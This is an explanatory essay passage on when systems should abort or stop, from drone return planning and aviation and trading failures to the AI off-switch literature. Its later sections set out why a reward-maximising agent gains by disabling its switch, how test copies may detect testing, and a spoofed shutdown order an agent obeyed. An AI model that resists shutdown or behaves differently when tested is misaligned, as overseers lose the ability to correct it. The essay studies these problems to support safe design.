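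The alternative is to simulate the backup behaviour during operation, starting from the present state, and check whether it ends somewhere safe. If the drone measures a change in the wind, it can update the simulation at once. Hobbs and colleagues count this as an advantage in changing environments, but warn that the prediction becomes more sensitive to errors as the simulated journey gets longer. The forecast is therefore least reliable when the drone is far from home and has the least margin for error.

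The simulation may also fail to finish in time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by storing a complete backup plan. At each step, the backup controller proposes a new sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's chosen action. The decision module accepts the sequence only if it can show that the sequence would keep the system safe indefinitely. Otherwise it follows the last sequence that passed. Neither controller needs to be correct, because a bad or late proposal leaves the old plan in place. In a simulation of 15 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks flying on their own caused a collision, while the same networks under this scheme kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

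The proof assumes that the system starts with a safe plan and that the decision module has an accurate model, including the range of possible disturbances. A stored plan can therefore go out of date. If the module checked the drone's last accepted plan, "fly home", for still air, a stronger wind can make that plan unsafe even though its commands stay the same.

### What physical trials revealed

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. How easily the robot can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. Jäger and colleagues divided the possible bends into narrow bands and computed a safe region for each band in advance, which took a laptop about 100 minutes for each version of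 the backup controller. In operation, the robot estimates the bend of the path ahead and accepts only states that are safe for every band it might meet. On a gentle bend, the restrictions for hairpins don't apply, so the main controller has more freedom.

To test this, they repeatedly reversed the main controller's steering and measured how far the robot strayed. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safe regions, looking one control step ahead (0.05 seconds) was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs, although the worst run reached 0.98 metres. They then tested the physical robot on circular tracks. The table adds up the results for three track curvatures and three backup arrangements.

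| Look-ahead | Times the backup took over | Breaches of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The robot could adapt its safe region to a bend, because the designers had included bends in the calculation, but it could not adapt to slip. Looking further ahead helped by making the backup take over earlier. This fix is sensible, but it replaces a proof with a margin found by trial and error, and a wet pavement might need a different margin. Jäger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding the missing effects to the calculation.

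Estimates of the context can also be wrong. To filter out noise, the physical robot averaged the bend over a longer stretch of path than in the idealised simulation, which can make a sharp turn look gentler than it is. The decision module would then use the wrong regions. In a final trial of only three runs on an urban track, with a neural network as the main controller and a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The trial used a setting between one that had failed and one that had worked.

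### Drone routing under uncertain wind

Two simulation studies from 2026, by overlapping teams, apply the return calculation to delivery drones that work from a truck. In both, the planner treats the route as a network of short segments and updates the energy required for each one as new wind estimates arrive. *Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner called EWR. Before the drone commits to a segment, EWR checks that the battery can cover the segment, the return from its far end, a safety reserve and an allowance for error in the wind estimate. The reserve grows when the wind or the battery reading is less certain.

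In these tests, the drone can deliver and return, abort early and return safely, or run short of energy on the way back. Counting the last two outcomes together as failures would hide whether the turn-back option worked. The table shows the results for wind records from a real weather station. Li and colleagues report the first two columns, and the safe aborts are the remaining missions.

| Planner | Delivered and returned | Failed to return | Safe abort |
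|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route, no wind | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| Fixed energy costs | 64.3% | 16.8% | 18.9% |
| Replans with latest wind | 76.9% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| D* Lite, a faster way to replan | 78.4% | 7.9% | 13.7% |
| EWR | 86.5% | 2.8% | 10.7% |

Replanning alone cuts failed returns by more than half compared with ignoring the wind. EWR cuts them by a further two-thirds, with fewer aborts. Among missions that went wrong, nearly half of the drones using the shortest route failed to get back, compared with about a fifth of those using EWR.

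The earlier study, *Robust Energy-Aware Routing for Air-Ground Cooperative Multi-UAV Delivery in Wind-Uncertain Environments* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly why the outcomes need separate columns. It tested a similar planner called BER. With half the normal battery and a coarse description of the wind, a planner that fixed its route at the start succeeded in 55.2 per cent of missions, and one that kept replanning succeeded in 56.4 per cent. But the fixed planner aborted all its other missions, while the replanner never aborted. In 38.2 per cent of its missions the replanner delivered the parcel without meeting the test for a safe return, and in another 5.4 per cent it failed outright. BER succeeded in 61.5 per cent of missions, aborted 34.3 per cent and delivered without an assured return in 4.2 per cent, with no outright failures.

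BER's zero should not be taken too literally, because the same planner failed in 3.5 per cent of missions in a separate experiment with the full set of checks. Failures rose to 19.1 per cent when the team removed the check on the energy budget, but only to 6.4 per cent when it removed the penalty for uncertain wind. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from checking before each segment whether the vehicle can still get home, and less from refinements such as the wind penalty. Neither study compared its planner with a plain replanner that keeps a fixed reserve, which would have been a useful test of this.

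No real drone flew in either study. EWR also does not account for battery ageing or predict sudden strong gusts, so its results provide little evidence about how it would handle the late headwind in the worked example if that wind arrived without warning.

### Keeping an abort route open

The point of no return can depend on another vehicle's speed as well as on the wind. In Haberfeld, Gahlawat and Hovakimyan (2020), *Risk-Sensitive Rendezvous Algorithm for Heterogeneous Agents in Urban Environments*, a drone has to meet a ride-share car and put a parcel on it. The driver may go faster or slower than past traffic data suggest, so nobody knows at take-off whether the drone can reach the car and still have enough energy to land.

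The planner calculates two routes at the same time. One meets the car and then goes to a landing site, and the other goes directly to a landing site. Both begin with the same stretch, which ends at a planned point of no return. While the drone flies that stretch, it tracks the car and improves its prediction of where the driver will be. The planner delays the decision as long as possible, then checks the risk of running out of energy. If the risk is acceptable, the drone goes to meet the car. Otherwise, it goes directly to a landing site.

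A later version, Haberfeld, Gahlawat and Hovakimyan (2021), *Safe Sampling-Based Air-Ground Rendezvous Algorithm for Complex Urban Environments*, lets the driver choose between several roads. It also shows why committing to a meeting that then fails is so dangerous. A drone that misses the car has to carry the parcel home, and in the paper's model energy consumption is proportional to weight. If the parcel makes up a quarter of the take-off weight, the flight home uses a third more energy than it would without the parcel.

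Haberfeld and colleagues say that the drone is guaranteed to land safely if it aborts, because nothing about the abort route is uncertain. They mention wind as a safety concern, but their energy equation has no term for it. While the drone waits, it learns more about the driver but uses up the slack that would protect it from an error in the return calculation. If it waits until the still-air limit of 600 seconds, it has no slack left, and a headwind of 1 metre per second would leave it 600 metres short. The planner therefore needs a wind allowance on the abort route as well. Whether the drone should abort earlier, while it can still get home, is a separate decision that also depends on the value of the delivery.

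### Knight Capital

For computer operators, turning back often means restoring the previous version of a program. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital tried this during a software failure and increased its losses. This account follows the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm, issued in October 2013.

Knight was preparing its order-routing software for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to each order, which had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the software. The function broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until it had filled the original order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. From then on, Power Peg,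 if activated, would keep sending orders even after the original had been filled.

A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. When the market opened, orders with the flag set to "yes" reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which began sending a stream of unwanted orders. Knight's staff looked for the cause while trading continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

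The old software had run for years without this problem only because no incoming order carried the flag. Restoring it was a natural thing to try, but many orders now carried the flag, and Power Peg started up on the other seven servers as well. To make the rollback safe, the staff would also have had to stop the flagged orders from coming in. Disconnecting the router would have lost Knight some business, but it would have worked whatever flags the orders carried.

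In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars and lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute. Even a perfect restoration could not have reversed trades already made. The SEC also found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff through such an incident, so they had to choose a safe state under pressure in a live market.

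### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was much too high relative to the airflow. In response, flight-control software called MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The pilots could turn this off with two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. They could then adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel in the cockpit. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report of April 2019, MCAS had activated twice by the time the first officer called for the cutout. A few seconds later, the flight recorder registered a third nose-down command, but the stabiliser did not move, so the off-switch had worked.

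But the stabiliser was still in a position that pushed the nose down. It stood at 2.3 units on the trim scale, compared with 4.6 before MCAS first activated. About a minute after the cutout, the first officer tried to adjust it by hand and said that it was not working. The engines were still near take-off power, and the captain's airspeed reading rose from about 305 to 340 knots while the motor was off. The force of the air on a stabiliser grows roughly with the square of the speed, so this rise was enough to increase the force by about a quarter. The pilots were also pulling back on their control columns to keep the nose up, which makes the trim wheel harder to turn.

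About two and a half minutes after the cutout, the recorder shows two short nose-up adjustments by electric trim, which means the motor was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. The final Ethiopian report, published in 2022, gave MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause and described the situation as unrecoverable. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. Part of the disagreement is about when the aircraft left its recoverable set. At a lower speed, turning the wheel would have taken less force. The pilots could also have used the motor to bring the stabiliser back before cutting its power, as a Boeing bulletin had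 noted four months earlier. The cutout stopped MCAS but also disabled the motor, which was the strongest means of undoing what MCAS had already done. On a parked aircraft, with no air flowing over the tail, a technician would have found that both the switches and the wheel worked.

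## Deciding whether to stop: the yes-or-no rule and its limits

A drone that can still get home may have no good reason to go. Suppose it is approaching a yard and its camera picks up movement behind a hedge, which could be children or washing on a line. The operator has to weigh a possible injury against a parcel that arrives late. The simplest method is to compare the expected loss from continuing with the expected loss from stopping, using four quantities:

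- p is the probability that the goal is unsafe.
- L is the loss if the goal is unsafe and the system pursues it.
- C is the value lost by stopping a task that was safe.
- K is the harm done by stopping itself, such as landing on a road.

If the drone continues, the expected loss is pL. If it stops, it causes the harm K in any case and also loses C if the task was safe, which has probability 1 − p. Stopping is therefore better when

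pL > K + (1 − p)C

Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

stop when p > (K + C) / (L + C)

With L = 1,000 and C = 50, in any unit, the threshold is 50/1,050, or 4.8 per cent, if stopping is harmless (K = 0), so the drone should turn back even when the yard is very probably empty. If stopping does 400 units of harm (K = 400), the threshold rises to 450/1,050, or 43 per cent. Once K reaches 1,000, stopping is never the better choice, because it does at least as much damage as the unsafe goal would.

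An engineer who fixes the threshold in software also fixes an assumption about K. Suppose the engineer set the threshold at 4.8 per cent because the emergency landing field was empty at the time, and a fair has since opened there, raising K to 400. At p = 0.3 the drone stops, for an expected loss of 435, when continuing would have had an expected loss of 300. The opposite mistake is worse in this example. If the engineer set the threshold at 43 per cent during the fair and the field is now empty, the drone continues, for an expected loss of 300, when stopping would have had an expected loss of 35. Both mistakes happen even though the sensors work and the estimate of p is correct.

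### A third choice

The drone could also slow down or hover at a distance while the operator takes a closer look. Suppose this adds a loss of 20 in time and battery and cuts the expected harm to a tenth. The expected loss is then 20 + 0.1pL. The table compares the three choices at p = 0.3.

| Choice | Expected loss if K = 0 | Expected loss if K = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 300 | 300 |
| Stop | 35 | 435 |
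| Hold | 50 | 50 |

In this example, stopping is the best choice when it is harmless (K = 0), and holding is a close second. When K rises to 400, a yes-or-no rule continues, because the expected loss is 300 for continuing and 435 for stopping. That comparison is correct, but it leaves out holding, which has one-sixth the expected loss of continuing. With K at 400, holding is the best option if p, the probability that the goal is unsafe, is anywhere from just above 2.2 per cent to 100 per cent. With K at 0, holding is best only when p is between 2.2 and 20 per cent.

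How much holding helps also depends on the environment. At p = 0.3 and K = 400, holding beats continuing if it removes at least 7 per cent of the expected harm, so the operator can badly overestimate its benefit and still be right to hold. At K = 0, it would have to remove more than 95 per cent of the expected harm to beat stopping. Holding also has a time limit. If each minute adds another 20 to the loss, then after 14 minutes the total exceeds the expected loss from continuing, and the drone is also getting closer to its point of no return. A hold is most useful when it gives someone time to find out whether the yard is empty.

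### Aborting a mission on an unreliable warning

The rule takes p as given, but an operator usually has to estimate it from imperfect warnings. Reliability engineers, who study how equipment fails, have built models for this. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* considers a drone inspecting power lines, which can be healthy, defective or failed. A failure is obvious, but the operator can't see directly whether a flying drone is healthy or defective. Every minute, software compares five measurements of the drone's motion with their intended values and shows a green or red light. The light is red 26.3 per cent of the time when the drone is healthy, and green 10.1 per cent of the time when it is defective.

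A red light is therefore about 3.4 times as likely from a defective drone as from a healthy one (0.899/0.263). Suppose the operator initially puts the chance of a defect at 5 per cent. If we ignore the chance of a new defect developing between lights, one red light raises this to 15 per cent, a second to 38 per cent and a third to 68 per cent. If the third light is green instead, the figure falls from 38 to 8 per cent. A policy that aborts on a single red light would discard most of this information.

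In the paper's example, the drone takes 25 minutes to reach the lines, 8 kilometres away, and then inspects them for 135 minutes. Failing to complete the inspection costs 2,000, and losing the drone costs another 2,000. If the drone turns back on the way out, the return takes as long as it has already flown. Once it has reached the lines, the return takes 25 minutes. The harm K from stopping is 2,000 times the chance that the drone fails on the way back. Unlike in the simple rule, K rises with p, because a defective drone is more likely to fail during its return.

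This changes the best policy. In the simplest version of the model, the mission has three stages:

1. Early on, the drone should abort if the probability of a defect is above a threshold.
2. In the middle, it should abort only if that probability lies within a certain range, which may be empty.
3. Near the end, it should always continue.

The third stage makes sense because little of the mission remains. The upper limit in the middle stage is more surprising, since it means carrying on with a drone that is almost certainly defective. Suppose aborting costs 2,000 plus 2,000 times the chance of failing on the return, while continuing to the end costs 4,000 times the chance of failing before the drone is back. If those chances are 20 and 70 per cent, aborting costs 2,400 and continuing 2,800. If the drone is in worse condition and the chances are 80 and 85 per cent, aborting costs 3,600 and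 continuing 3,400. The drone will probably crash either way in the second case, so the operator may as well try to finish the inspection.

That conclusion depends on what the model counts as a loss. It treats a crash on an empty mountainside and a crash on a school as equal losses. Over a town, an operator with a failing drone should look for somewhere empty to put it down instead of continuing or flying back to base. The paper suggests planning rescue sites as future work.

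The team tested its policy in 10,000 simulated missions for each of two failure patterns. In one, the time from defect to failure clusters around a single typical value. In the other, half of the defects cause failure after about half an hour on average, and the rest after more than two and a half hours.

| Abort policy | Cost, single pattern | Drones lost | Cost, mixed pattern | Drones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
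| Count recent warnings | 1,063 | 19.8% | 1,293 | 26.8% |
| Predict remaining life | 1,090 | 20.7% | 1,249 | 29.4% |
| Simplified three-state model | 1,063 | 19.8% | 1,295 | 27.2% |
| Full model | 1,013 | 18.8% | 1,116 | 24.6% |

The team made failures far more common than they are in practice to make the differences between policies visible, so these loss rates are not realistic. The simpler policies cost 5 to 8 per cent more than the full model for the single pattern and 12 to 16 per cent more for the mixed one. Counting warnings does fairly well for the single pattern, and an operator might reasonably accept a 5 per cent higher cost for a rule that anyone can check by hand.

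The full model also had an advantage that it would not have outdoors, because the simulation used the same failure rates and warning errors that the team had used to compute the policy. Suppose turbulence makes a healthy drone show red 60 per cent of the time. Two red lights in a row should then raise the estimated probability of a fault from 5 per cent to only 11 per cent, but the software would still calculate 38 per cent and might abort a healthy drone's flight. The drone could not compute a new policy in flight, because that took nearly six hours on average, even with the paper's faster method. The paper leaves uncertainty about the failure rates and warning errors to future research.

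### The argument that the button comes too late

These calculations assume that someone is looking for signs of danger before the harm occurs. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The "big red button" is too late* (2018), object that proposals for AI stop buttons mostly try to ensure that a system won't prevent people from pressing the button, without explaining how anyone would know when to press it. Some damage has already happened if the operator waits for bad behaviour, so to act earlier the operator needs evidence of what the system is about to do.

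A system can also learn something dangerous long before it does anything that looks like an emergency. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a driverless car that keeps learning on the road. The car slows down when it recognises pedestrians waiting at junctions, so it gradually stops recognising them and arrives sooner. A passenger would notice only a slightly faster journey until the car hit someone. Stopping the car would not erase what it had learned, so it could behave the same way after a restart.

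Their alternative is an "ethical core", a layer of software that runs underneath the AI system, where the system can't detect or alter it. It works as follows:

1. At irregular intervals, the core sets up a simulation that matches what the system's sensors currently report.
2. It copies the system and runs the copy in the simulation while the original keeps working.
3. It puts the copy in a situation that tests an ethical principle and has a known acceptable response.
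4. If the copy passes, the core shuts the copy down and the original carries on.
5. If the copy fails, the core freezes the original as well, and a small shutdown program takes over the motors and brings the machine to a state in which someone can safely switch it off.

One of their examples is a rescue robot whose score depends on how many wounded people it reports. It might learn that injuring healthy people raises its score. If the core showed the copy a healthy person in a simulated earthquake, it could expose this before the robot hurt anyone.

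This would stop the system when a test predicts harm, rather than when the harm occurs. But Arnold and Scheutz concede that passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour. They have no method yet for judging harms that build up slowly or for dividing responsibility between several connected systems. They would prefer a system with explicit rules that engineers can verify, and they propose the core for cases where nobody can inspect the system's workings.

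Tests can also miss rare failures. If the robot would misbehave in 1 out of 200 scenarios, 100 randomly chosen tests would find no problem about 61 per cent of the time. In addition, the copy must not realise that it is being tested, which is hard to ensure. Perez notes that AI models in shutdown experiments often suspect they are being tested.

The simulation can also be out of date. The core sets the simulation's starting point from current sensor readings, but the simulation still uses the designers' model to predict the consequences of each action. If a rescue robot's brakes have worn down, its simulated copy could stop before reaching a person whom the real robot would hit. The core could then report that the robot makes acceptable decisions, even though they would be acceptable only if the brakes were good.

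### The case for a simple stop

A simple stop is much easier to check than the ethical core. An engineer can test an escalator's stop button by pressing it and measuring how far the steps travel, without predicting what the escalator would otherwise have done. Perez points out that riders can recognise the hazard without expertise and press the button without permission. The ethical core needs a realistic simulator, a supply of good test scenarios, a way to copy a running system and a shutdown program that can control the machine. A fault in any of these could let a dangerous system keep running.

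Arnold and Scheutz would keep the button as one back-up among others, and their own design ends in a shutdown. The disagreement is mainly about how much a button can achieve without a good way of noticing danger. That depends on how quickly the harm unfolds. Perez cites Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), whose monitor for AI agents caught about 95 per cent of violations, with an average warning of 3.7 steps. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, that gives a person 37 seconds to react. If it takes two steps a second, the warning lasts less than two seconds, which is enough for an automatic stop but rarely for a human one.

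A button that anyone can press also leads to needless stops. On an escalator, a sudden halt can injure riders. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed without checking who was giving the order, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges. The K in the binary rule was large in this case.

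Failing to stop at all may be the more common problem. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Because these were all cases of harm, they provide little evidence of how often people stop systems that are working safely. A designer would need both rates to choose a threshold.

### Agents that recognise trouble and ask for help

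Designers can train an agent to recognise actions it can't undo, instead of relying on a person to watch for trouble. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a way to do this from the order of past events. When a glass falls from a table and shatters, no recording ever shows the pieces becoming a glass on the table again. A rubber ball bounces, so recordings show it on the floor both before and after it is in the air. The method trains a neural network to predict which event in a shuffled pair came first. If the network assigns a very high probability to one order, the method treats the change as irreversible.

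This estimate can trigger a fixed penalty for each irreversible action, which discourages the action but still allows it, or a filter can use it to block such actions completely. In a standard test that involves balancing a pole on a cart, even an agent that chose its actions at random lasted the full 50,000 steps with the filter, while ordinary learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000. But a complete ban would be too strict for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Ferret and his co-workers estimate that about half of its levels require at least one irreversible push. The agent that received a penalty solved nearly all the levels.

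In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to call a person when they get stuck, for example after a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. A person labels some of the agent's past states as reversible or irreversible, and a classifier learns to predict the label for new states. A stuck agent stays stuck until someone resets it, so the person can find where it got stuck by repeatedly checking the middle of a recording and searching only the half that contains the change. For a recording of 100,000 states, this takes about 17 checks.

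An agent asks for a reset when the classifier estimates that the chance its state is reversible is below 50 per cent. In simulation, the agents asked for about 80 resets while training to move a mug and about 124 while training to insert a peg, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Other methods needed up to 15 times as many. The 50 per cent threshold treats a needless request and a missed one as equally bad. If staying stuck were 100 times as bad as making a request, the agent should ask as soon as the chance of being stuck passed 1 per cent.

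Xie and colleagues assume that the transition rule stays fixed, and their labelling method depends on this. The method labels every state that came before a reversible one as reversible too. If a drone flew through an air corridor on Monday and got home, the method would label the corridor as reversible. If the city closes the corridor on Tuesday, the label is wrong, but the classifier still makes the same prediction because the drone's position and battery reading look the same as before.

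In a maze task, the classifier marked the path to the goal as reversible and nearly everything else as irreversible, including areas from which the agent could have returned. Xie and colleagues see this as useful because it keeps the agent from exploring places it doesn't need. But if something later blocked the path, the agent would treat a safe detour as irreversible. Xie and colleagues also warn that the classifier can fail to recognise irreversible states that the agent first encounters late in training, which delays the call for help.

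A proven bound limits how much performance the agent can lose if its estimates of reversibility are slightly wrong, but the bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100. An error of 0.01 in the estimates already puts the bound above 200, more than the agent could lose.

The agent also asks for help only after it appears to be stuck. This works when a mug falls off a table, because a person can put it back. A drone that has passed its point of no return needs someone to reach it before the battery runs out. To be useful there, the classifier would have to predict, early enough for help to arrive, that the drone is about to get stuck.

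### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Airline pilots have a strict yes-or-no rule for landing. If the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned at a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, the approach is unstable and the crew must "go around" (climb away and try again). The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, reported in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that crews go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Nearly all the crews that carry on land safely.

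Those safe landings are part of the problem, because they lead pilots to think the rule is overcautious. Suppose that an accident costs $500 million, a needless go-around costs $5,000 in fuel and delay, and a go-around has a one in a million chance of causing an accident, which makes K $500. The binary rule then says to go around if the chance of an accident on landing is above about 1 in 91,000. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000, the crew should clearly go around. Yet a pilot who continued 50 such approaches would have a 99.5 per cent chance of never having an accident, and so couldn't tell from personal experience that the risk was well above the threshold.

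Experience can also come from the wrong environment. Suppose an aircraft has 2,200 metres of runway left after touchdown and needs 1,000 metres to stop at the correct speed on a dry surface. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that lands 10 per cent too fast needs 1,210 metres, still well within the runway. Rain that halves the braking force doubles both distances. The aircraft then stops after 2,000 metres at the correct speed, but at the higher speed it needs 2,420 metres and runs off the end. A pilot who has often landed slightly fast on dry runways has learned very little about this case.

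Going around has its own dangers, since the crew must add power and climb close to the ground. In March 2016, a Flydubai Boeing 737 crashed during a go-around at Rostov-on-Don in Russia, killing all 62 people on board. Pilots therefore have some reason to see the manoeuvre as risky, but that risk has to be compared with the risk of landing. The Foundation recommended that airlines revise their definitions of a stable approach so that crews would find them relevant. If a rule requires a go-around for many approaches that pilots regard as harmless, they may come to ignore it in dangerous ones too.

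### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. This account follows the technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise released in January 2024 with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

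The car was right to stop, and it had already done so. The mistake was to then pull over, which the designers considered safer than staying in place. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision because it clears the traffic lane. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after side impacts. One of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

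The choice between staying in the lane and pulling over also has a threshold. Suppose staying causes 10 units of expected harm, and pulling over causes 10,000 units if someone is under the car and none otherwise. Pulling over is better only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 1,000. An estimate that low isn't justified when the car has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her. The software classified the crash as a side impact, which in effect set the chance close to zero.

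The pull-over manoeuvre would have worked as intended in tests on a clear road. The woman's position changed its effect, and the car's internal description of the scene did not include her. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them remain stationary after collisions like this one.

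## Removing an agent's reasons to interfere with its switch

The rocket, the airliner and the robotaxi failed in ways their designers had not expected, but none of them gained anything by escaping a stop. An agent that learns to maximise a reward can gain a lot by escaping one, because switching it off ends its rewards.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.99, so each step of delay makes a reward worth 1 per cent less. If it runs for ever, its total is

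1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Now suppose that each step carries a 5 per cent chance that someone switches the agent off for good, after which it earns nothing. Its expected value V is the present reward plus the discounted value of carrying on, which it does 95 per cent of the time:

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.95 × V

This gives V = 1/0.0595, or about 16.8. The switch lowers the agent's expected reward by about 83, so the agent gains by disabling it if doing so takes away less reward than that. The table shows what the agent gains by disabling the switch for other values.

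| Chance of switch-off per step | Discount 0.9 (total 10) | Discount 0.99 (total 100) | Discount 0.999 (total 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9 | 500 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 50 | 909 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 83 | 980 |

Even a rarely used switch matters to a patient agent. If the chance of its being used is 0.1 per cent per step, the least patient agent in the table loses 1 per cent of its total and the most patient loses half.

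An agent can also have a reason to get itself switched off. If it loses 1 at every step, running forever is worth −100, while being off is worth 0. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, notes more generally that an agent has a reason to interfere with its switch unless the reward it expects from carrying on is exactly zero.

Whether the agent acts on the incentive depends on how much it would lose by interfering, and that can change after testing. If it would lose 90 by disabling the switch during the tests, it leaves the switch alone. If a software update then gives it access to its own settings and the loss falls to 5, the same agent with the same reward disables the switch. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the game-playing program MuZero as an example of the safe case. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and could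 not stop them, so its goals do not affect whether it is shut down. The goals of a more capable agent with more access could affect this.

### Learning as though nobody had interrupted

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied a milder problem, in which a person occasionally interrupts a robot while it is learning and the robot later resumes. Their warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the owner shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the job, outdoor work earns it only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors. The owner only meant to keep the robot dry and still wanted the boxes brought in.

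Safe interruptibility is the property that such interruptions do not change the behaviour that the agent ends up with. To get it, Orseau and Armstrong first make the interruption part of the agent instead of part of its surroundings. Their interruption scheme has three components. I(s) is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly state s calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed the button. π_INT is the policy that the agent follows while interrupted, such as standing still. θ is a cap on the probability that the interruption takes effect. Together they give

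P(action | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(action | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(action | s)

where π is the agent's own policy. A cap below 1 means that the agent sometimes ignores the button. Orseau and Armstrong accept this early in training, because an agent that always gets interrupted at the same place would never learn what lies beyond it, but they require θ to rise towards 1. In one version θ = 1 − c/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to the state and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores 1 press in 10 after 100 visits and 1 in 100 after 10,000. A smaller c makes it more obedient but slows its exploration.

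The rest depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s. After every step, they move one entry of the table towards a target, using the reward r and the next state s′:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

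An example from the paper, with a discount factor of 0.5, shows why the difference matters. In the first room, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to a second room for a reward of 1. In the second room, it can get 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, always taking the action with the higher reward is worth 2, and always staying in the first room is worth 1.8.

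Suppose someone interrupts the agent half the time in the second room. Q-learning looks up the best action there, which is worth 2, so its target for moving is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The forced action has its own entry in the table, and a low value there doesn't affect the maximum. Sarsa uses whatever action the agent took. Half the time that is the forced action, which earns 0 and is worth at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Sarsa's average target for moving is therefore at most

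1 + 0.5 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 1.75

This is less than 1.8, so the Sarsa agent learns to stay in the room where nobody interrupts it. A modified version, Safe Sarsa, fixes this with a small change. After an interruption, it replaces the forced action in its target with one drawn from the agent's own policy, so it learns the same values as it would have without the interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the same can be done for methods that adjust a policy directly. The question matters because developers train many language-model agents with such methods.

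### What is left when the environment changes

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and can get from any state to any other. A crashed drone can do neither. The second assumption also excludes the agent at the start of this section, because an agent that is switched off for good cannot reach any other state. The guarantee therefore covers only temporary interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for environments where the agent can make irreversible mistakes, but it applies only to an ideal agent that no real computer could run. That agent must also keep exploring forever, and the environment must contain no chance events.

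Endless exploration can be extremely slow. Suppose a robot has four possible actions in a place where the button is always pressed. Under the paper's schedule with both constants set to 1, the robot has a 1/(4n) chance on its nth visit of trying a particular action that neither its own policy nor the interruption favours. Between its thousandth and millionth visits, it will try that action fewer than two times on average. If a dangerous ramp gets a railing after the thousandth visit, the robot may take hundreds of thousands of visits to find out.

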